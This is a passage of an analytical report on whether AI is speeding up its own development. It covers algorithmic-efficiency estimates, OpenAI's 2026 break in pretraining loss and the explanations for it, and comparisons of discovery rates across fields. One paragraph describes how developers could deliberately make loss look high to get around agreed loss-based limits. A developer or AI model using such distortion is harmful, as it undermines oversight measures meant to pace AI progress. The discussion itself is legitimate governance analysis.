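k is hard to measure because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. In its benchmark study from December 2025, Epoch AI got around this by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Scores at the frontier rose by 0.297 a year more than growth in compute could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, which means that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

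The estimates differed across the three families, though. A lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. The family with the highest k (0.20) implied fourfold growth a year, and the one with the lowest (0.12) implied 20-fold growth.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applied the same method to METR's time horizon. Within two families of models, 1% more training compute made the time horizon about 0.45% longer. At that rate, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for the time horizon to double every seven months. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for better algorithms.

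### Comparing progress with research effort

Long before AI could do research, algorithmic efficiency was already growing several-fold a year. A large residual is therefore evidence of AI feedback only if it is large compared with the research effort behind it.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort as a weighted average of growth in staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Each input's weight is its share of research spending. These weights make sense if a company moves money between staff and chips until an extra dollar brings the same progress from either. If the company spends badly, the weights reflect only what its managers believe each input contributes. The alternative is to adjust total research spending for inflation, but no existing price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper while salaries don't.

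Suppose a company's ECI score rises by 14 points in one year and 18 in the next, close to the pace at which record scores rose before and after October 2025. Suppose also that k is 6.5, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the ECI, and that the company spends a third of its research budget on staff and two thirds on experiments.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in ECI score | 14 points | 18 points |
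| Growth in effective compute | 8.6× | 16× |
| Growth in training compute | 4× | 4× |
| **Growth in algorithmic efficiency** | **2.2×** | **4.0×** |
| Growth in staff | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Growth in compute for experiments | 3.3× | 3.3× |
| Growth in research effort, without AI | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency expected from that effort | 2.2× | 2.2× |

In the first year, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(14 ÷ 6.5), or 8.6. Dividing by the fourfold growth in training compute leaves a factor of 2.2. The company's return to research is the logarithm of 2.2 divided by the logarithm of 3, or about 0.7.

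In the second year, effort triples again, so algorithmic efficiency should grow another 2.2-fold, but it grows fourfold, about 1.85 times as much as expected. This surplus would include any AI feedback, along with everything else the analyst failed to measure.

The last step is to decide whether to count the compute that runs AI researchers as an input. Suppose this compute grew 50-fold in the second year and averaged a tenth of the research budget. (OpenAI's reported 100-fold rise in six months makes such growth more plausible.) If the analyst counts it, research effort grows fourfold instead of threefold, and the surplus shrinks from 1.85 to about 1.5, because much of the effect the analyst was looking for is now counted as growth in inputs.

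It is therefore best to calculate the surplus both with and without AI inference among the inputs. If inference is left out, the surplus includes everything that AI researchers contributed. Counting it narrows the surplus to what the company got beyond its extra spending, for instance because each AI researcher became more capable.

That improvement in quality may be large. Cunningham and colleagues use older research on the trade-off between training and running models to estimate that one ECI point is worth roughly 16–35% more inference compute. At 14 points a year, the same chips would do the work of between 8 and 67 times as many a year later. The range is too wide to be of much use, but it suggests that counting chips alone could badly understate growth in AI labour.

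The return to research is stable only when growth is steady. If a company suddenly runs far more AI researchers, their compute counts as an input immediately, but many of their discoveries reach a finished model months later. Measured progress per unit of effort could therefore fall just as AI feedback was getting stronger. Comparing progress with effort from about six months earlier would help correct for this delay.

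### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is now mostly of historical interest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about three a year. By design, the estimate excludes everything that happens after pretraining.

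In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who co-led that study, gave a much higher estimate: algorithmic efficiency grows about tenfold a year, counting all of training. This is an informal judgement, and he admits that it might change from day to day.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a low-end estimate of 2.1-fold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, obtained by adding up the effects of individual inventions.

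| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training, including some reinforcement learning | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| Epoch AI, benchmark study | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's 2026 estimate | All of training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

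The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2–6× a year for improvement in algorithmic efficiency, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives 3–60×.

The 2024 estimate of 3× and the 2026 estimate of 10× cover different parts of training and use different methods. Treated as two points on a trend, they would imply that algorithmic progress had slightly more than doubled in speed, since a doubled pace would turn 3× into 9×. Ho's own interval for the doubling time runs from a year down to about two months.

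Estimates of the inputs vary less than estimates of progress. Estimates of yearly staff growth range from 1.6-fold, which Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, to threefold, and the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but those figures also include the cost of serving customers. In the example, changing staff growth from 1.6-fold to threefold would raise the growth in research effort only from 2.6-fold to 3.2-fold, so most of the uncertainty comes from the measure of progress.

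Using one method for both periods cancels many errors, since they will be the same before and after. An error in k doesn't fully cancel. Cunningham and colleagues got 6.5 by comparing many different models, and because models with more compute also tend to have better methods, their k probably includes some algorithmic progress. Converted to ECI points, the average k for the Llama families is only about 4.0. With that value, algorithmic efficiency in the example grows 8.3-fold in the first year and 22-fold in the second. Both numbers are much higher than with 6.5, but the speedup is 47% instead of 80%.

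The same uncertainty affects the estimate of whether AI feedback could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that if algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by 15% for the feedback to sustain itself. They estimate the actual increase at about 9%, based on a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over 16 points of progress, and they think even that is too high. But if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. Lowering k to 4.0 as well raises the threshold to 12%, which is above it.

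### What else can enlarge the residual

Training compute is the most obvious problem, because companies have published little about it since 2024. If training compute in the example had actually grown sixfold in the second year, algorithmic efficiency would have grown 2.7-fold instead of fourfold, and most of the surplus would disappear.

Analysts can also undercount compute in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, because they usually count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Part of that apparent efficiency gain comes from the uncounted compute used to train the larger model.

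Missing data can also make progress look too slow. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* leaves out company models whose training compute is unknown, and its author expects this to make the estimate too low.

Tadepalli reports a useful cross-check that doesn't require training compute, based on the price of getting a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, Tadepalli finds that this price fell by a factor of about three a year for models with downloadable weights. That agrees well with the older pretraining estimates, but it measures the cost of running a model of a given ability, which can fall without any change in the cost of training one.

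Estimates can also mislead because many assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61, while shared algorithmic progress was 7.5-fold over the whole period studied. If a more efficient company takes the lead, the residual at the frontier jumps even if nobody's research has sped up. Ho gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a month of progress would imply a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, over a year.

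#### Data and reinforcement learning

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for what remains after compute is counted, because much of it comes from better data. Patel and Han's experiment supports him, since data accounted for more of the gains than recipes did. The 2019 text collection they used contained about 9 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate models to predict which text would help most.

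Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. An analyst who leaves this input out of research effort will mistake a bigger data budget for better research. But AI systems also write and filter training data, so some of the gain from data comes from AI speeding up its own development, and subtracting all of the gain would understate that effect.

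Reinforcement learning can cause even larger distortions. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. With a k of 0.168, the difference between their scores looks like a 28-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency in about five months, even before accounting for the drop in compute. Much of that gain came from scaling up reasoning training.

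The time-horizon data show the same effect. If the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues found still holds and training compute still quadruples each year, a drop in the doubling time from seven months to four implies that algorithmic progress rose from 3.4-fold to 24-fold a year, which is 2.6 times as fast on a log scale. But the relationship comes from models without reasoning training, and compute spent on reinforcement learning may lengthen time horizons much more than the same amount spent on pretraining. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* expects the boost from reinforcement learning to fade in 2026 or 2027. If the residual stayed high after that, AI feedback would become a better explanation.

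#### Gains that appear only at large scale

The equation for the residual assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute whether the model is small or large. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small LSTMs, a leading design for language models before 2017, and small transformers, the design that replaced it. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy level of loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

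Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, at 2023 training budgets, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data reduces it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other inventions they tested gave small gains that were about the same at every scale.

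So one invention from 2017 kept adding to measured algorithmic progress for years because companies kept training larger models. This makes it harder to separate AI feedback from investment. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which researchers already have excellent algorithms but not enough compute to use them fully, and capability is proportional to the square of training compute. An analyst who expects capability to be proportional to compute would attribute half of the growth to compute and the other half to algorithms. If training compute then went from growing fourfold a year to sixfold, measured algorithmic progress would also go from fourfold to sixfold, even if researchers had no new ideas.

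The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The efficiency of a modern kind of transformer appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs as companies scale it up, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

Scale probably doesn't explain everything. The experiments used tiny models, and the results for 2023 rest on an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho also points out that capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. Even so, a rise in the residual is much stronger evidence of AI feedback if training compute was growing steadily at the time.

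### The threefold-acceleration threshold

Setting a threshold for effective compute as a whole avoids having to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used such a threshold in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

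The survey defined growth in effective compute between two models through a thought experiment. A team has only the algorithms from the time of the earlier model and about three months to adapt them to larger training runs. Growth is the factor by which the team would have to increase its compute to match the later model. Because no single benchmark can compare models so far apart, a hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether the team's model matched the later one, based on the economic value of each.

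The eight AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and the ten superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting other kinds of events, gave 8%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements after pretraining were the part most likely to speed up. When asked to assume that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

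These forecasts date from August 2025, before most researchers relied on coding agents, and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The definition is now more useful than the probabilities, though a large enough wave of investment would also meet it.

This threshold is demanding. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, or a millionfold over six years. Growing a millionfold in two years would take thousandfold growth each year. If training compute kept quadrupling every year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 250-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, which is about six times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

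Thousandfold growth would raise the ECI by about 45 points a year if k is 6.5, or 28 if k is 4.0, compared with the recent pace of 14 to 18. That growth would also have to last for two years.

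## The 2026 break in pretraining loss

A company can measure pretraining progress directly from the loss of each base model instead of inferring it from benchmark scores. OpenAI's loss data contain one of the sharpest bends in any public series on AI progress. The bend is probably real, but it looks so large mainly because OpenAI's base models had improved little in the preceding years.

### What OpenAI published

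On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text, and that other methods only harness that intelligence. He knew competitors would learn from the numbers where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

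*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If "chocolate" gets 50%, the loss on that word is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. If it gets 90%, the loss is 0.11. The model's loss is the average of these word losses over the whole test text.

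Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. In the nine months after the break, the fitted line drops by about 0.12, more than it dropped from 2022 until the break.

Techkoll reports that METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model at the end of the series, so the bend doesn't depend on that model.

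The losses of individual models look less regular than the two lines. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and was lower still for the internal model.

GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, is the exception. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. So the first part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI's newer models back to a level the company had already reached. If METR had plotted only record-low losses, as Epoch AI does with record capability scores, the steep part would probably begin in April 2026 rather than February.

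The steep part also contains fewer independent data points than models, because several models can share a base. gw infers that most of it comes from only two large new base models. The pace of 0.156 a year is therefore more a description of 2026 than a reliable forecast for 2027.

### How unusual the new slope is

Loss normally falls more slowly as models improve. Researchers have found that it roughly follows a scaling law:

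loss = E + a × C^(−α)

C is effective compute, and *a* and α are constants. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because even a perfect model couldn't always guess, for example, what a programmer will call a new variable.

Suppose the removable part of the loss starts at 0.5, α is 0.15 and effective compute grows tenfold each year. Loss would fall by 0.15 in the first year, 0.10 in the second and 0.07 in the third. Effective compute would have to grow 35-fold in the second year to repeat the first year's improvement. A straight downward line on a chart of loss over time therefore requires faster and faster growth in effective compute, and a line that bends further downwards requires even faster growth.

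The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much faster effective compute grew. Loss falls at a rate proportional to the product of α, the remaining removable loss and the growth rate of effective compute. α and the remaining removable loss are the same just before and just after the bend, so a slope 7.1 times as steep means that the logarithm of effective compute grew 7.1 times as fast. This holds for any α and E, provided that the newer models still follow the same scaling law.

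The table shows how fast effective compute would have to grow after the break, given how fast it grew before. The columns cover METR's range of ratios.

| Yearly growth before | After, if 4× as steep | After, if 7.1× as steep | After, if 10× as steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 3.8× | 11× | 29× |
| 2.5× | 39× | 670× | 9,500× |
| 12× | 21,000× | 46 million× | 62 billion× |

Effective compute normally grows about twelvefold a year across the industry, with training compute growing fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The last row can't be right, because no company's effective compute grew 46 million-fold in a year, or even 21,000-fold. The effective compute behind OpenAI's base models must therefore have been growing far more slowly than the industry's before 2026. In the top row, OpenAI's effective compute goes from barely growing to growing at roughly the normal rate, which is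 enough to make the loss curve seven times steeper.

A slow start is consistent with the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If OpenAI's algorithmic efficiency had tripled each year during that time, the company could have reached the same loss with about a twentieth of the pretraining compute. It may have used much of this gain to make models smaller and cheaper to run. It used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The loss trend therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's researchers stopped finding better methods during the flat stretch, or that they suddenly found seven times as many when loss later fell steeply.

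### The catch-up hypothesis

gw proposes a history that would produce the bend without any help from AI. For two years, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining. Its researchers kept finding better methods in the meantime, and the company kept acquiring chips, but neither had much effect on its base models. Early in 2026 it solved the problems with its large training runs. It then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used its spare compute for a few larger runs in quick succession, some of which may have overlapped.

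The dates are consistent with this account. Spud, the base model that Brockman described as the result of two years of research, dates from around March 2026, close to METR's break. The five to six months between Spud and the next base model are long enough for a training run of three to four months. gw calls this account "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis, but doesn't claim that the account is definitely right.

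The numbers could also fit a catch-up after the stall. Suppose that OpenAI's loss would have fallen at a steady rate without the stall. Two years at only 0.022 a year would leave OpenAI behind that trend, and nine months at 0.156 a year would close the gap if the steady rate were about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the old slope. If that rate corresponds to twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute, OpenAI needed roughly a 140-fold gain in those nine months. A training run 16 times as large, with methods nine times as efficient, would be enough. Two years of normal industry growth would produce the same gains.

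The hypothesis therefore doesn't require implausible numbers, but it does require a very large increase in the size of the training run, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures that would confirm it. Describing the two years as a failure is also too simple, because OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a base model with much lower loss, during that time. The problem may have been that the company couldn't yet get such a low loss from a model cheap enough to offer widely.

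Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect the same pattern of delayed progress if companies agree to a temporary limit on pretraining loss. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, but nobody would use them in a frontier model. If a company later broke the limit, its models would improve very quickly until they were close to their original trend. The speed of that catch-up would reflect the backlog of unused algorithms, not how fast the company's researchers were working.

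If OpenAI is only catching up, loss should therefore go back to falling by about 0.06 a year or less once it has used up its backlog. The internal model's lower loss suggests that the decline hadn't slowed to that rate by November, although the lower loss might come from one more step in the same series of larger runs.

### Larger runs, better algorithms and AI assistance

Catch-up combines two ordinary causes, more compute and better algorithms, with an unusual delay. Either could also have bent the curve without a backlog.

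If larger training runs were the main cause, the bend should disappear in a plot of loss against training compute instead of time, because the newer models would lie further along the old curve. Raschka has asked for this chart. If algorithms were the main cause, the newer models would lie below the old curve, with less loss for the same compute. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

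The chart wouldn't separate the two causes perfectly, because some methods help only in large runs. If OpenAI had collected several such methods, its first successful large run would have shown all their benefits at once. The methods would then seem to date from 2026 on the chart, even if researchers had invented them in 2024.

AI-assisted research is one source of better algorithms, and loss and compute data can't distinguish it from other sources. The main evidence is the timing, which counts against coding agents as the cause of the initial bend.

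Agent use rose sharply later in the year. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, interprets OpenAI's internal charts as showing a tenfold rise in researchers' use of AI since July. Over the same period, the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. The agents may have made each experiment more useful, but they apparently didn't greatly increase the number of ideas OpenAI could test. Anything they contributed after July also came too late to explain the bend in February.

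Pachocki's own forecast supports this. Lorica reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly due to AI, could come as early as 2027, and he presumably knows more about OpenAI's pretraining than anyone outside the company. AI could still have made a smaller contribution in 2026, for instance by helping to find the faults that had held up large runs.

OpenAI's researchers were using agents daily by mid-August 2026. If an idea takes about six months to reach a finished base model, the first models to benefit fully from the agents should finish training in about February 2027. If AI assistance is behind the faster progress, the trend should steepen again then. That would be much better evidence of AI feedback than the 2026 bend, whereas a slowdown would favour the catch-up explanation.

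### Whether the test became easier

OpenAI used the same test text for every model, but that text could still have been easier for newer models because of how OpenAI trained them.

Soon after the chart appeared, Ord raised the worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, because code probably makes up a larger share of recent training data. A model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better, even if it predicts other text no better. In their study of data and training recipes, Patel and Han avoided this problem by comparing models on a set of benchmarks. They considered loss on a fixed text unsuitable because they varied the training data.

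The best evidence on this objection comes from models with downloadable weights. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his main result barely changed with the choice of text. He concludes that measuring loss on code makes little difference.

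This makes a pure code effect less likely but doesn't rule one out at OpenAI. The companies in Ivanov's sample may not have changed their training data as much as OpenAI may have in 2026. His correlations were also weaker for individual collections of text than for the mixtures, and OpenAI's test comes from a single codebase.

Leaked test data would be a more serious problem, since a model can predict text very well if it was trained on that text. According to Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company, OpenAI kept its codebase out of GPT-4.5's training data so that it could use the code as a test. But OpenAI's coding agents now work in that codebase every day. If OpenAI trained later models on records of that work, parts of the test text, or very similar code, could have ended up in their training data. There is no public evidence that this happened.

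Newer models could also have a lower loss because the test sample is recent enough to contain a lot of AI-written code. OpenAI's models write much of the company's new code, and a model can probably predict text more easily when a related model wrote it. OpenAI could easily check this explanation by calculating the loss separately for files that people wrote before coding agents existed.

How models split text into tokens can also distort the trend. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text. For example, if the loss were 0.5 per token and the new tokens were 5% longer on code, the switch alone would raise the loss by 0.025, which is more than a year of progress at the old rate.

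An uncorrected switch in 2024 would therefore make the earlier trend look too flat and METR's ratio too high. It couldn't produce a sharp fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again that year. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, instead of the number of tokens, corrects for such a switch. Ivanov normalised his losses so that they didn't depend on how each model splits text into tokens.

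OpenAI also admits that the amount of test text is small. Every model is tested on the same text, so a strange sample would affect all of them, which makes the small size less worrying on its own. It matters more in combination with the other problems, because a few repetitive files that newer models had learned to predict could noticeably move the average of a small sample.

Larsen and colleagues describe ways to distort loss deliberately. A model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable, yet its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. A company could also train its models to predict several tokens at once, or train them on data that worsens their loss in ways that are hard to undo. OpenAI had little reason to do any of this before November 2026. If developers agree to limits based on loss, they will have a reason to make their loss look high, and later data will be harder to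 interpret.

None of these problems looks large enough to explain the whole bend. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that it is an artefact, and Ivanov's results support that view. Measurement problems more likely exaggerated the ratio than created the acceleration.

### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. METR added a comparison to its analysis and, according to Techkoll, thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test texts, so METR warns against comparing the numbers directly.

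Even a rough comparison is useful, because the explanations imply different results for Anthropic. If AI assistance had caused most of OpenAI's bend, Anthropic should have a bend of similar size, because it relies heavily on AI for its research. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration in capabilities to that help. If OpenAI was catching up after a stall, a company that hadn't stalled should have a smaller bend or none. Anthropic's bend is smaller, which favours catch-up as the explanation for the unusual size of OpenAI's.

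Catch-up at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. Something that affected both companies may have contributed, such as larger clusters of chips, better training data or AI assistance. A modest acceleration shared by both companies would be a more interesting sign of AI feedback than OpenAI's sevenfold one, because one company's history couldn't explain it. The change at Anthropic is still too unclear to support much of a conclusion.

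### Why capability scores did not bend

If OpenAI's base models suddenly began to improve much faster, its finished models should have done so too. But neither the ECI nor the MCI, METR's own capability index, shows a break in early 2026. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex, released that February, a score of 156.2, only 1.1 points above GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out eight weeks earlier. At the existing rate of improvement, the gain would have been about two points.

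METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a research note on 5 December. As Techkoll summarises it, they think that loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence, so they would have expected the indices to break as well. But models also differ in how much they gain from extra output tokens, such as long chains of reasoning before an answer, so benchmark scores can rise even when loss barely changes. The balance between progress from lower loss and progress from better use of output tokens has varied among OpenAI's models, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its full reports.

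As a simplified example of how the explanation could work, suppose that OpenAI's score rises by 14 points a year, with one point coming from lower loss and 13 from better use of output. If the contribution from lower loss rises to seven points and the contribution from better use of output falls to seven, the score still rises by 14 points a year, even though the loss curve bends sharply.

Each half of this example has some support. Kaplan notes that large-scale reinforcement learning raised Anthropic's ECI scores a great deal with almost no change in loss. Ivanov found the same pattern in the 19 models he studied. At a fixed loss, their ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the pace at the frontier of open-weight models, so lower loss would account for roughly the other half. His formula, which uses only loss and release date, explains 90% of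 the variation in scores.

The weak point of METR's hypothesis is that gains from reasoning would have to shrink just as gains from pretraining grew, and by about the same amount. This would be less of a coincidence if the same decision caused both. OpenAI has a limited supply of chips and researchers, so putting more of them into pretraining could leave fewer for reinforcement learning. The easy gains from reasoning training may also have been running out, which would have given OpenAI a good reason to return to pretraining.

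A second possibility is that part of the fall in loss was too narrow to matter, for example because the models got better at predicting OpenAI's style of code but not at solving problems. In that case the lack of a break in the indices would be accurate. A third possibility is that the indices are too noisy to show the break. A sevenfold change in pace would be easy to see in them within nine months, but lower loss may add only a few points a year to a score, and a change that small could stay hidden for longer.

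Evaluators could test METR's hypothesis with existing models by running OpenAI's models from GPT-4o onwards on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output. If the hypothesis is right, scores under the limit should start rising faster in 2026, while the extra gain from unlimited output should grow more slowly than before. If the limited scores don't start rising faster either, a narrow improvement or a measurement problem becomes more likely.

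The loss data's value as evidence of AI feedback depends on whether OpenAI's progress outside pretraining slowed down. If better pretraining only made up for slower gains elsewhere, OpenAI's overall progress didn't speed up in early 2026, even though progress in pretraining did. If AI systems had greatly accelerated all of the company's research, we would expect its overall progress to have sped up too.

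### Observations that would separate the explanations

OpenAI could test most of the explanations with records and models that it already has. The table lists the most useful observations.

| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Old and new models lie on one curve when plotted against training compute |
| Better algorithms | New methods reach a lower loss than old ones with the same compute and data |
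| AI-assisted research | The important methods came from work in which agents played a large part, and loss falls even faster from early 2027 |
| Catch-up | The important methods date from 2024 and 2025, and loss soon slows to about 0.06 a year |
| More code in the training data | Loss on other kinds of new text bends much less |
| Leaked test data | Loss on code written after training ended bends much less |
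| Longer tokens | The earlier trend is steeper when OpenAI measures loss per byte |

The checks on the test itself would take the least compute, because OpenAI wouldn't have to train anything. It could run its existing base models on fresh code and on text from other fields, and report the loss per byte. A bend of similar size on all of these texts would remove most of the doubt about measurement.

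Separating the effect of compute from that of algorithms requires the training compute of each base model, along with experiments that train old and new recipes at several sizes, because a small experiment would miss methods that work only at large scale. To separate human catch-up from AI assistance, OpenAI would also have to establish when its researchers found the main improvements and what the agents contributed. Until then, catch-up is the best explanation for most of the bend, because it fits the timing and the flat years before 2026 and explains why Anthropic's bend is smaller.

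## Comparing trends that AI helps with and trends that it does not

OpenAI's loss curve is hard to interpret because it comes from a single company with an unusual history. Comparing many fields of research partly avoids this problem. If AI speeds up discovery, the fields that use it most should accelerate first and most, while similar fields that hardly use it should change little. In 2026, mathematics and the search for software vulnerabilities accelerated sharply. Public data show no clear change in progress on algorithms, the field that matters most for AI speeding up its own development.

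### How the comparison works

Suppose that discoveries in a field grew by 20% a year before its researchers adopted AI and by 100% in the following year. Some of the acceleration could come from new funding, so an analyst also looks at a control, a similar field that did not adopt AI. If growth in the control rose from 20% to 50% over the same period, the analyst assumes that the first field would also have grown by 50% without AI. It grew by 100%, so the analyst estimates that AI left it with a third more discoveries at the end of the year (2.0 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33). Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

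The method works only if everything else affected both fields equally. An AI boom brings money to many kinds of computing research, publicity draws people into a field, and cheaper chips let people run more experiments even without AI assistants. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the number of papers in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, while most other categories had sped up little. Brand suspects that language models had mainly led to more research about language models, although the growth could look like feedback because AI researchers use AI heavily. Papers in most fields did not contain more results, and established researchers did not write more papers after accounting for their growing number of co-authors.

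AI can also affect the controls. If researchers leave a control field where AI is useless for one where it helps, progress in the control slows and the comparison overstates AI's effect. If AI helps the control a little, the comparison understates AI's effect. Even chip production is not a perfect control, since AI now writes some of the code used to design chips.

The timing rule described earlier applies to each field separately, with a delay that depends on how long its research takes. A field should also speed up again after much stronger models arrive. The cause of an earlier acceleration may still be affecting the field later. For example, the number of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people solved rose in 2024, before the burst of AI solutions in 2026, and nobody has a good explanation for the earlier rise.

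Simply correlating AI use with discoveries would be misleading. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule reported a correlation of 0.95 between the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England. Both had been falling for decades. The logarithms of any two quantities that grow at constant rates have a correlation of 1, even if the quantities are unrelated.

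Comparing growth rates removes the shared trend. An analyst can then check whether discoveries grew unusually fast a few months after AI use did. A burst of funding could still speed up both, so this test also needs a control.

It also helps to require several indicators to agree. The economist William Nordhaus did this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which examined whether computing was about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. If it was, productivity growth should have been speeding up and capital, such as machines and software, should have been earning a growing share of national income, among other signs. Capital's share had risen, which on its own could have suggested that a singularity was near. But productivity growth had not sped up, and most of his other tests were negative too, so he concluded that a singularity was not near.

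### METR's study of discoveries

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a collection of public data on vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms. They chose January 2026 as a trial date for the break in trend and looked for changes in slope by eye. They call their conclusions loose. AI agents collected and analysed the data, so some errors probably remain.

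The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker might exploit. The table shows four of METR's series. The pace column gives the 2026 count, scaled up to a full year, divided by the 2025 total.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3× | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11× | 18, and possibly 9 more |
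| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8× | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5× | 26 |

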